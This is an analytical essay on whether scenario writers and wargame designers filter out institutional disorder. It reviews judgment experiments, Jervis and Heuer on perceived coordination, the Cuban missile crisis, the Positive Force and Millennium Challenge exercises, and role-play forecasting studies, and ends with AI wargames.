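For house prices, the word "surprising" led to clearly wider ranges. With a recent median of £264,244 as the starting point, the average range was about £190,000 in the "surprising" group, £90,000 in the "plausible" group and £75,000 in the "probable" group. Psychologists often express such gaps as d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, and by convention call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The "surprising" range was wider than the "plausible" one by d = 0.66 and wider than the "probable" one by d = 0.85. The "plausible" range was wider than the "probable" one by only d = 0.27.

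The effects for COVID-19 deaths were much smaller (d = 0.29 and d = 0.33), and the gap between "plausible" and "probable" was not statistically significant. A few very large answers seem to have influenced the averages. Among people who saw a simple diagram and gave "surprising" values, the average range was about 40,000 deaths, but the standard deviation was three times as large. With a more complex diagram, the average "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one.

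Participants also rated 11 statements about the word in their instructions. In the "plausible" group, ratings for "an understandable and compelling story", coherent causes and the absence of obstacles tended to go together, and were separate from ratings of how likely an outcome was. So these participants could distinguish a good story from a likely event when they thought about the words. But the values they gave were close to those from the group asked for probable values, which is a problem for planners who rely on plausibility to widen the range of outcomes people imagine.

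It is less clear that surprise would help a writer of AI scenarios. The participants were not experts on epidemics or housing, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas scenario planners usually work in groups for days. They also gave numbers, and a very high house price is not an example of institutional disorder. A writer trying to be surprising might likewise invent a faster breakthrough or a bigger attack and leave the institutions as orderly as before. The experiment measured how wide the ranges were, which anyone can increase, but did not test whether wider ranges led to better decisions.

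### When imagining more makes forecasts worse

The strongest evidence in favour of filtering comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock had expected that scenario exercises might make experts more open-minded and so more accurate. In exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, experts imagined in some detail how various outcomes could come about, then judged how likely each was. The more ways they imagined, the more probability they assigned, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The exercises could also make forecasts less accurate. For instance, experts who raised their estimates for the various routes to Quebec's independence became less accurate, because Canada did not break up.

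The experts who suffered most were the ones Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. They usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. But foxes saw some merit in each new scenario and gave it some probability. Hedgehogs could dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theory, and in this case filtering out the ones they found unconvincing protected them.

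A theory that Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, called support theory, explains how this result and the fault-tree result can both be true. It proposes that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

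An event usually gets more support when it is described as a list of its parts than when it is described in general terms. Suppose that "something goes wrong inside the company" has a support of 2 and "nothing goes wrong" has a support of 3. The judged probability of trouble is 2/5, or 40 per cent. If the trouble is instead described as "a feud, a lost message, a leak or a sudden resignation", and each of the four has a support of 1, the judged probability rises to 4/7, or 57 per cent, without any new information about the company.

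Removing branches from a fault tree reverses this process. So readers will tend to think disorder less likely if a threat model leaves it out, and more likely if the model lists a dozen kinds. Which readers are closer to the truth depends on how often institutions actually fall into disorder, which experiments on judgment can't measure.

Vividness also affects how common people think an event is. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They thought that homicide killed about as many people as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. They generally overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated quiet ones that kill one person at a time. Merely discussing an unlikely hazard can also make it seem more likely, according to Slovic and colleagues, who mention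 scientists who raised remote risks of recombinant DNA research and soon regretted it. A boardroom coup is also dramatic and easy to remember, so a writer who has just read about one may overrate that kind of disorder while underrating more mundane kinds, such as a memo that nobody opened.

Forecasts that ignore stories have a good record. Tetlock compared 284 experts with simple statistical rules, and rules that assumed the recent past would continue did better than the experts. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that a forecast of no change in exchange rates did about as well as the leading models over periods of up to a year. Analysts can find reasons to expect an upheaval more often than upheavals happen, so even a dozen clever reasons may not make one likely.

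But forecasting no change is different from forecasting order. If two executives have not spoken for a year, the simplest forecast is that they will not speak next month either. For a company nobody has studied, the equivalent is to find out how often similar companies had feuds, leaks or confused authority during a crisis, and to assume about the same rate. A writer who assumes smooth cooperation without checking that record is not being cautious, and may be predicting a large improvement on it. Tetlock's results therefore support excluding improbable events, but not excluding events because they seem improbable, since people's sense of what is realistic may not match the record.

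### An experiment on disorder itself

None of these experiments varied how orderly an institution was. The details they added were an invasion, a price rise and a man's age, and the causes they left out were flat batteries and faulty ignitions. A direct test of the hypothesis would have to vary how orderly an institution is and keep everything else in the scenario the same.

The experimenter would first need a record of real crises in companies and government agencies, with a count of how often various complications occurred. She could then choose pairs of complications that were about equally common and equally damaging. Suppose that a routine legal review and a quarrel between two executives each delayed a response by two days in a tenth of the cases. Some participants would read a scenario with the review, and others the same scenario with the quarrel. In half the copies, an earlier passage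 would foreshadow the delay by mentioning a new legal rule or an old argument over budgets. Some readers would rate how realistic the delay seemed, and others would estimate how many of 100 such companies would have a delay of that kind.

If readers find the quarrel less realistic than the review, even though the two are equally common, they are applying a plausibility filter to disorder. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that the earlier passage should close much of the gap. Reliably detecting a difference of d = 0.3 would require about 175 people per group, about twice as many as Derbyshire and colleagues had for each word. Few specialists in AI policy would be available, so each would probably have to judge several scenarios.

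A second stage would test writers, since they might keep a quarrel that readers would doubt. Experienced scenario writers would get a draft containing orderly and disorderly complications of equal length and equal importance to the plot. They would shorten it by a quarter and note why they made each cut. If they cut both kinds at the same rate, that would suggest they were cutting for simplicity. Half the writers would get a draft about a real company and half about a fictional one, and comparing the two groups would show how much of the cutting is due to tact.

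The last stage would test whether people become more accurate when they reject details that seem unrealistic. The experimenter would disguise some little-known crises and mix the true details with invented ones, and participants would decide which details to believe. If they rejected most of the invented quarrels and few of the real ones, their sense of what is realistic would be helping them tell the two apart. If they rejected both equally often, it would not be helping, and they would be removing true events from the story simply because the events were quarrels.

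## Historical cases in which outsiders saw more coordination than there was

None of those experiments asked people to judge whether an institution was orderly. Governments have to make that judgment whenever a foreign power does something unexpected and they must decide whether anyone ordered it. Decades later, historians can sometimes check the answer in both sides' files.

### Jervis's cases

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed 14 hypotheses about the mistakes governments make when they interpret each other. The ninth is that they see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is, and underestimate how much of it comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings and subordinates who don't follow instructions.

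One of his cases is a dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. While the two governments were trying to settle it, their agents in Samoa behaved provocatively. Officials in Washington and Berlin tended to assume that their own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each government grew more suspicious of the other.

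A hot-headed consul exceeding his orders would explain a provocation as coherently as a hostile policy would. Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments favoured details that helped to explain the story, but both explanations do that. If officials still preferred the hostile policy, a general liking for coherent stories isn't enough to account for it, and they were biased toward order in particular.

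Other mistakes came from talking mainly to one part of a government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had spoken mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so. In the 1960s America's allies may have overestimated its commitment to a shared NATO nuclear force, because they dealt mainly with the officials who were keenest on it.

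Jervis's main explanation is that outsiders don't know the details of how another government makes decisions. They see only the finished policy and find it simpler to construct a rational explanation for it, even though they know such an explanation would not fit their own government's policies. People who write about AI companies from outside are in a similar position, and some simplify further by treating several companies as one.

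If Jervis is right, people should see more disorder in their own organisation than in a rival's. He cites a 1963 book on the US House of Representatives, in which Charles Clapp reported that Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined and united. They can't both have been right, so at least one party was mistaken, though perhaps about itself rather than its rival. A congressman who sits through all his own party's quarrels may think it more divided than it is.

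Jervis developed the argument in a 1976 book, which Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* quotes at length. "Like confusion, stupidity is rarely given its due," Jervis writes. He also argues that inside knowledge is only a partial help. Leaders know that their own government bargains over policy, but they assume that their agents carry it out as instructed unless they have evidence otherwise. If the same is true of companies, a former employee writing a threat model might depict a realistic argument over whether to suspend an AI system, then have everyone carry out the suspension without mistakes.

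A writer who makes the mistake Jervis describes never thinks of disorder, so she has none to remove. His cases are therefore better evidence that threat models contain too little disorder than that writers remove it because it seems unrealistic.

### Analysts who know better

Heuer (1999) makes a version of the argument that is closer to a plausibility filter. His book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, is a collection based on articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter on cause and effect, he says analysts know that accidents, blunders and badly executed orders often decide what happens. But they have to turn fragments of evidence into a coherent story, and random causes are hard to fit into one, so they overestimate how far other countries pursue consistent, rational policies.

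Heuer thinks this leads analysts to read too much into a remark by an official who is speaking only for himself, to expect a government to stick to a plan it doesn't have, and to mistake weak leadership for cunning. When a government contradicts itself, they suspect deception, although its ministers may simply disagree.

His second reason for the missing disorder is that evidence of it seldom arrives in time. The full story usually emerges only in memoirs and government archives. An analyst who leaves out a feud because she has no evidence of one may be doing her job properly. A scenario writer doesn't have that excuse, because she invents all the events in her story and has no more evidence for the orderly ones than for the disorderly ones.

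Heuer takes the claim about centralised direction from Jervis's 1976 book and refers readers to the same pages for historical examples, so his chapter doesn't independently confirm Jervis. He adds an account of how the mistake could affect an analyst's work, but he doesn't count how many intelligence reports contained it.

### Three explanations of the blockade of Cuba

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missiles alone, and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained this choice in three ways. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner sets out much of Allison's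 evidence to dispute it.

Allison's rational actor model treats the government as one person who lists the options, predicts their consequences and picks the best. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade because it showed firmness, stopped further shipments and left him free to order an air strike later. This explanation is convincing and gives a historian no reason to look further.

The organisational process model focuses on what large organisations had already prepared to do. The Air Force had a plan for bombing many targets as part of an invasion but none for a small strike on the missiles, so its officers talked of some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known missile sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, which meant the Soviets might move some of them just before an attack, so the Air Force's commander would not guarantee that a small strike would destroy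 them all. By the end of the first week, when Kennedy decided, his advisers no longer regarded a small strike as a real option. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile.

In the governmental politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials who want different things. The committee in charge of U-2 flights decided on 4 October to photograph western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force argued over who should fly the plane, and the successful flight happened ten days later. Allison thought the date mattered a great deal. If the flight had happened three weeks earlier, Kennedy would have had time to consider his options before any missiles were ready to fire. If it had happened two weeks later, the Soviets would have finished shipping the missiles, and a blockade would have been pointless.

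A threat model based only on a rational actor would therefore leave out the wrong entry in an Air Force classification and the quarrel over an aeroplane. It would still predict the blockade, so leaving them out matters only if they affected the decision.

### Did the disorder change the decision?

Krasner argues that they probably didn't. The quarrel accounts for only five of the ten days. A U-2 set out on 9 October but its engine failed, and bad weather then caused further delay. An earlier pause in flights over western Cuba, from 10 September, was a reasonable precaution. The Soviets had just installed anti-aircraft missiles there, and losing a plane might have forced the United States to end the flights altogether.

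He also doubts that a more confident Air Force would have changed Kennedy's mind. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected to a surprise attack partly on moral grounds and compared it to Pearl Harbor. The president had learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion to distrust optimistic military estimates. Officials also did not simply speak for their departments, as the bargaining model suggests they do. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first favoured diplomacy, and two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and the presidential aide Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president rather than to any department. Krasner points out that a president chooses his advisers and decides whom to listen to, so they bargain largely on his terms.

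Krasner does allow that when time is short, a president may have to accept the options his departments give him. He also finds Allison more persuasive about what happened after the decision. Kennedy followed the blockade closely and ordered the Navy to move it in from 800 miles to 500, to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time. Allison suggests that the ships did not move in. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew of any contact. On one submarine, an officer's objection may have prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Krasner concludes that the risks were even greater than Kennedy knew.

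Two incidents on 27 October show the problem from both sides. An American U-2 was collecting air samples near the North Pole, as part of a routine programme to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, when it got lost and entered Soviet airspace. (Krasner dates this to 22 October.) The northern lights had prevented the pilot from navigating by the stars. To someone in Moscow who pictured Washington as a rational actor, the flight could have looked like a final reconnaissance before a nuclear attack. The organisational model gives the correct explanation, that nobody had cancelled a routine flight. The bargaining model adds little, since no official wanted the plane to be there. Khrushchev did not treat the flight as an attack, but the next day he asked Kennedy whether it was a provocation and warned that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

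On the same day a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy called this an escalation by the Soviets, and his advisers tried to reconcile it with a conciliatory letter from Khrushchev. But Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission. As Jervis's hypothesis predicts, the Americans were looking for a policy that connected the letter to the missile when there wasn't one. Even so, Kennedy refused to bomb the missile site in reply, though his advisers had agreed to do so. Both leaders considered that the other side might have acted deliberately, but neither relied entirely on that explanation.

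Krasner thus leaves room for a scenario writer to use the rational actor model for a decision that has a leader's full attention, where it may be adequate. The model is much less reliable for describing how the hundreds of people who have to carry out that decision will act.

### Disorder between rational actors

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) mostly set aside the historical evidence and criticize Allison's logic. They think his rational actor is far too simple. It seems to have only one goal at a time, makes a single choice at a single moment, and has no uncertainty. The model also doesn't account for how an opponent might respond. When the model fails to explain the crisis, readers may conclude that no unified, rational government could have behaved as the real ones did, but Allison never tested a good version of the model.

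They also find it hard to tell his other two models apart, because both can describe several imperfectly rational officials with conflicting goals. Confusion can also arise among competent people who want the same thing. If each member of a team sees a different part of the situation, and sees it unreliably, they still have to work out who should tell what to whom. A threat model could therefore be too orderly even if everyone in the institution it describes is competent and shares the same goal.

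One of Bendor and Hammond's examples shows how an orderly government can look confused. The United States chooses between close and casual inspection of Cuba, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Soviet one.

| | Soviets install missiles | Soviets hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Close inspection | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
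| Casual inspection | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the Americans always inspect closely, the Soviets will hold back. But then the Americans would do better to save the effort and inspect casually. That makes it worthwhile for the Soviets to install missiles, so close inspection becomes worthwhile again. Each side has to be unpredictable because the other could exploit a fixed choice. Suppose the Americans inspect closely with probability p. Installing missiles is then worth (1 − p) − p to the Soviets, and holding back is worth p. The two are equal when p = 1/3. The same calculation for the Americans gives a probability of 3/5 that the Soviets install missiles.

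The Americans in this game inspect closely a third of the time, with no pattern. A journalist who noticed this might reasonably write that the US government was indecisive.

### Plans that looked like confusion

Real observers have also made the opposite mistake of seeing less coordination than there was. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 was one of the largest centrally planned operations in history. According to later accounts by men who were with him, Stalin at first suggested that German generals might be acting without Hitler's knowledge. American analysts made a milder version of the mistake before India's nuclear tests in 1998. As Heuer describes it, most of them apparently dismissed the new government's promise to acquire nuclear weapons as campaign rhetoric, but the government meant to carry it out.

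Governments can also create the appearance of division on purpose. Jervis notes that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies better. A foreign diplomat who noticed that an ambassador's assurances didn't match his government's actions might have concluded, wrongly in this case, that the government was divided.

Historians may make the same mistake, because officials have a reason to exaggerate confusion afterwards. Krasner's example is the Vietnam War. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and former Kennedy aide, described it as a war that no president had wanted. Krasner thinks the presidents' own beliefs and overconfidence explain the war better, and that leaders may prefer the public to think them "ineffectual rather than evil". If he is right, memoirs describe more confusion than there was. That would weaken the case against orderly threat models,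 because the record of real crises is the standard for judging them.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Jervis chose examples that fit his hypotheses, so they can't show how common a mistake is. Suppose observers interpret 100 incidents, of which 80 are planned and 20 are muddles. If they mistake 15 of the muddles for plans and 15 of the plans for muddles, they will report 80 plans, which is the correct number, and on average they have no bias toward order. A historian who described only the 15 muddles mistaken for plans could still make them look biased.

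People rarely notice this problem unprompted. Heuer describes an experiment by the psychologist Jan Smedslund, who gave nurses 100 cards, each representing a patient, and asked whether a certain symptom was related to a certain illness. In one version, the symptom and the illness appeared together on about 25 cards, and 18 of 19 nurses thought there was at least a weak relationship. There was none, because the illness was just as common among patients without the symptom. More than half the nurses had considered only the cards that showed both the symptom and the illness.

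Filling in the missing cases is harder in history than on cards. Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately governments perceive each other when nothing goes wrong. A country's intentions may be impossible to establish even with all the records open. And if an official says there is a 90 per cent chance that an incident was deliberate, finding that it was an accident doesn't prove him wrong.

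Jervis warned in 1968 against assuming that people who were wrong had reasoned badly. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis finds that each fitted the evidence to what he already believed. An official who assumes that a foreign plane is following orders may likewise be guessing sensibly, since most planes do follow orders.

The cases show that capable, well-informed people sometimes mistake disorder for policy when the stakes are very high, and offer a believable reason why. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to choose the incidents before knowing how they turned out. They could take every recorded border violation by a military aircraft over ten years, note what officials on the other side thought at the time, and then look for the pilots' orders in the archives.

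## Which events wargames and exercises allow into play

Unlike historians, people who run wargames can start a crisis and watch what the players do, so a game might produce blunders and quarrels that a writer working alone would not think of. But designers can remove disorder beforehand when they choose which events may happen, and umpires can remove it during play when they rule on whether a surprising move succeeded.

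### How an exercise is built

A sponsor, such as a military command, commissions an exercise to test a plan, train its staff or study a problem. Designers turn those aims into a starting situation and a list of scripted events, which a control team introduces at set times. The players respond, and umpires decide what their actions achieve, using their own judgement or a computer model. An exercise can combine scripted events with free play, in which the players choose their own moves and nobody fixes the outcome in advance.

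In *On Free-Form Gaming*, his guide for RAND, William Jones (1985) recommended loosely structured games for studying crises within organisations as well as between nations. He wanted the players collectively to know the issues and processes they were simulating.

A designer can script disorder, for instance by announcing that nobody can reach the defence minister, and players can create it by misreading a message or refusing to cooperate. Sponsors have practical reasons to avoid both. An argument about who may order an evacuation, for example, can use up the morning meant for practising it. Organisers apply a plausibility filter when they cut the argument because they think real managers would never have it, rather than to save time. In each of the two best-known cases, the people in charge gave both kinds of reason for the same decision.

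### The hijacked airliner

In April 2001 American military planners were preparing an exercise called Positive Force. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that monitors North American airspace, proposed an event in which terrorists hijack a commercial airliner and fly it into the Pentagon. The planners rejected the proposal, and on 11 September that year hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon.

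The proposal became public in April 2004, when the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, released an email about it. Terry Ropes, a special operations officer who had been on temporary assignment at NORAD, had written the email a week after the attacks. Mail & Guardian's *‘Unrealistic’ war game pooh-poohed before 9/11* (2004) quotes from the email, in which Ropes said that the military's Pacific Command did not want the event because it would distract from the exercise's objectives, and that officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected it as "too unrealistic".

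Officials confirmed the refusal. In *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill*, a Defense Department spokesman told CBS News that planners wanted to help national leaders respond if an accident or attack disabled the Pentagon's operations centres. The hijacking was one of several proposals they rejected. Another spokesman, whom Bender (2004) quotes in *Pentagon crash ‘too unrealistic’*, said the scenario "would have become a whole exercise in and of itself". He added that people at the time had not thought it practicable, which could mean too hard to stage or too unlikely to bother with.

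Danielle Brian, director of the group that released the email, gave the other explanation in the *POGO letter to Hon. Thomas K. Kean*. She told the commission investigating the attacks that military officials had refused because they thought the event too unrealistic. She attached the email describing the Pacific Command's objection but did not mention the objection in her letter.

Both explanations can be true, and they probably influenced each other. A planner who thinks an event could happen will accept more disruption to include it. The surviving accounts do not show whether the planners would have accepted the hijacking if it had caused no disruption, or whether they would have rejected it because of the disruption alone.

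NORAD did practise for other hijackings. It told reporters that it had held four exercises a year, which normally included hijacks, but that it had never intended to use lethal force in them, because pilots normally landed safely and the hijackers then began to negotiate. That same month, USA Today reported that in the two years before the attacks NORAD had also run drills in which hijackers used airliners as weapons. One imagined target was the World Trade Center, and in another drill fighters staged a mock shootdown of a jet loaded with poison. According to the excerpt on OODA Loop, NORAD confirmed these exercises and described them as regional drills. The Week's *Eerie drills* adds that NORAD's spokesmen pointed out that the fictional hijackers had taken off from abroad. A mock shootdown is hard to reconcile with NORAD's first statement. Some of its officers found such an attack realistic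 enough to rehearse, so the refusal in April reflects the judgement of one group of planners and not of the whole military.

The case is indirect evidence about institutional disorder. The rejected proposal concerned an enemy's method of attack, and the planners still meant to put the Pentagon's operations centres out of action, which was the main source of confusion. People also remember this refusal only because the event later happened. NORAD said the planners had rejected many other scenarios, and nobody has counted how many of those deserved to be rejected.

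### The sinking of the Blue fleet

A year later, umpires reversed an event that had happened in play. In July and August 2002 more than 13,500 American service members took part in Millennium Challenge, a mixture of computer simulation and live manoeuvres. U.S. Joint Forces Command organised it to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations, according to its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. In a scenario set in 2007, an American force, Blue, faced Red, the forces of a rogue general in a fictional Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general. Nate Jones recalls in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had promised free play in which Van Riper had a chance to win.

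*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a secret report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, describes how Van Riper fought Blue in the exercise. Because he knew Blue could intercept his communications, he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. He told his officers what he wanted and let them work out how to do it. Blue had issued demands that expired on 27 July. Early that morning, Van Riper watched more of Blue's amphibious ships enter the Gulf and decided to strike first. By Nate Jones's account, missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

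Van Riper had prepared this attack carefully, although people often describe it as a triumph of improvisation. The day before, he had rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft, keeping them over land, and saw no reaction from Blue. A Blue assessment dated 15 July had noted that Red's training was consistent with preparing simultaneous missile strikes on a valuable American ship. The control team, by contrast, improvised after the attack.

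The control team ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious vessel, and the game continued. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had judged the losses far heavier. When the staff discovered that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, the officer removed all the hits by those missiles, but this saved only one ship. Van Riper reports that the control team had reached its figure by working backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

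His report also lists moves that the control team refused or restricted, usually with the reason it gave him.

| Red's intended move | Reason the control team gave |
|---|---|
| Lay mines and attack ships in the weeks before play began | Blue could not adjust its orders during that gap |
| Start attacks at night | Too few people to run the simulation around the clock |
| Hide whether the general was obeying his government | Too few American officials available to deal with the problem |
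| Have terrorists shoot down an aircraft bringing in Blue's forces | The computer processing Blue's deployment could not stop or change its run |
| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded | Out of character for the general; later, too secret a response for this exercise |

Only the first reason for refusing nerve gas was a judgement about realism. Van Riper disputed it, because the character he had been given was explicitly willing to use chemical weapons. The other reasons concerned staff, computers, schedules and secrecy. If exercises generally resemble this one, they leave out awkward events mainly because those events are difficult to run.

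The third refusal bears most directly on institutional disorder. Van Riper wanted Blue to face an enemy whose chain of command was unclear. The general might have been rebelling against his government or acting for it, and terrorists, pirates and a fishing company also had aims of their own. If Jervis is right that governments tend to see such disorder as a single coordinated opponent, this could have been a valuable test. At the outset, the control team ordered that the general be an obvious rogue. The exercise director reversed that order two days later, but Van Riper saw no sign that Blue ever recognised the ambiguity.

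From 29 July the director sent instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and might have to switch off any that survived. When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the control team had Red surrender two. Blue also could not find the general, so the staff scripted his location each day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser. He concluded that the result had been "preordained" from 31 July at the latest.

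### The organisers' reply

Kernan answered the criticism at a press conference on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet. But he said the real ships taking part had to stay in designated training lanes, and the simulation had moved the virtual fleet to match them. This put the fleet in view of the shore, whereas the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic. The Navy complained to him that it never fights that way.

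Kernan's explanation for the ban on chemical weapons differed from both reasons Van Riper had received. He said transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops would have missed their exercise if the landing had been delayed. In a real war, the commander would have waited for the gas to clear or landed somewhere else. Kernan said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, and "emphatically" denied that anyone had decided the results beforehand. He also accepted that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's perspective, and regretted using the words "free play".

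The misplaced ships are a good reason not to treat the sinking as a forecast of a real battle, but they do not justify the later scripting, because defeating an enemy who has orders to surrender is no evidence that a way of fighting works. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on how organisations test their own plans, defended the refloating to Nate Jones because a fifth of the participants were in live exercises that needed the fleet. That seems right, and the refloating would have been harmless if the published findings had given the first result its full weight. The official report, which Joint Forces Command released in 2012, is 752 pages long and describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

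Some disorder arose without anyone planning it. Van Riper complains that Blue's press officer banned a woman playing a journalist from future briefings because she was a "thorn in his side". Van Riper thought that in real life this would have caused outrage in the region and might have stalled negotiations. Kernan told reporters that a weapons specialist who lacked some of the information chose the wrong munition for a store of chemical or biological weapons, and that the choice never reached the commander. The strike would have had horrific effects on civilians. Van Riper describes what may be the same strike and says the umpires ruled that it caused no casualties.

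The control team was also an institution under pressure. It changed the rules for night fighting twice in two days, which confused some participants. Blue's staff said afterwards that they had produced many messages intended to influence Red, but for some reason nobody passed them on. Because these incidents happened in a real military organisation with real deadlines, they may be better evidence of how such organisations behave than anything in the scenario, though an analyst of the exercise would naturally dismiss them as faults in the simulation.

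### Whether role-players predict real decisions

Which events an exercise allows hardly matters if its players behave nothing like real decision-makers. The best evidence that players can behave like them comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who asked people to act out real disputes and compared the outcomes with what had actually happened.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared decisions reached through role-playing with predictions made without it. Each role-player read a description of one role and adopted it, then read an account of the dispute. The role-players formed groups, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts. They negotiated, usually for up to an hour, and then marked which of a short list of decisions their group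 had reached. Most were students with no knowledge of the case. Other participants, also mostly students, read the same material and predicted the decision, as did game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically and took part by email.

One of the first six disputes had no players on the opposing side. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) left that dispute out and added three new ones. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision. "Chance" means picking from the list at random.

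| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment at a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
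| Syria and Iraq over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of that would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. The most common role-play ending was right in seven of the eight disputes, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be, their median guess was higher for game theorists (50 per cent) than for role-play (40 per cent).

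The steel company is the closest of these cases to a quarrel inside an AI developer. Its managers had conflicting interests and had to decide whether to invest in expensive new technology. Green based the case on a television documentary about British Steel. He had 17 groups of ten students play the policy committee, and ten of the groups reached the real decision, which was to buy two new plants. The game theorists, who read the same descriptions of the managers, did worse than chance at predicting the decision.

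Green thinks role-play has an advantage because it brings complexity and emotion into the forecast. He quotes the economist Martin Shubik, who wrote that formal game theory assumes that players calculate accurately with almost no effort, know everything about their surroundings, and have clear goals that do not change during the game. An institution made of such players would be very orderly.

### Objections to the role-play experiments

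Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green chose his three new disputes partly to meet this objection, looking for types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy was 39 per cent on the new disputes and 26 per cent on the old ones, while role-play scored 63 and 61 per cent. Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. He was not a neutral judge, since several of the disputes and many of the role-play results came from his own earlier work.

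A more serious problem is that the game theorists may not have used game theory. Green found no sign that any of them had built a formal model. They were unpaid volunteers, 21 of the 558 people he first approached, and some spent ten minutes or less on a forecast. Those who spent longer were no more accurate. The experiments therefore compare role-play with the opinions of people who know game theory. Green also admits that eight disputes are a small sample, that he cannot show they are representative, and that he or others wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the disputes had ended. Forecasters in an ongoing crisis cannot know whether their list includes the eventual decision.

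The main limitation of Green's experiments as evidence about institutional disorder is that he scored only the final decision. A group could reach the right pay settlement without any of the walkouts and misunderstandings that led to the real one. The results show that interaction between people with different interests can reveal outcomes that a person reasoning alone tends to miss. They do not show that disorder improved the forecasts, because Green did not compare quarrelsome groups with calm ones.

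People who commission a game may dismiss a useful result because they find it implausible. Green describes a case at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. When the government was about to split a rival generator into three, Contact had its executives play the managers of the new competitors. Their behavior in the game differed so much from how they thought competitors should and would behave that the company, which had not interfered during play, ignored the result afterward. A manager later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

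### Games about advanced AI

Wargames about AI usually combine rivalry between states with rivalry between companies. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has run its own wargame more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The game begins in a fictional April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

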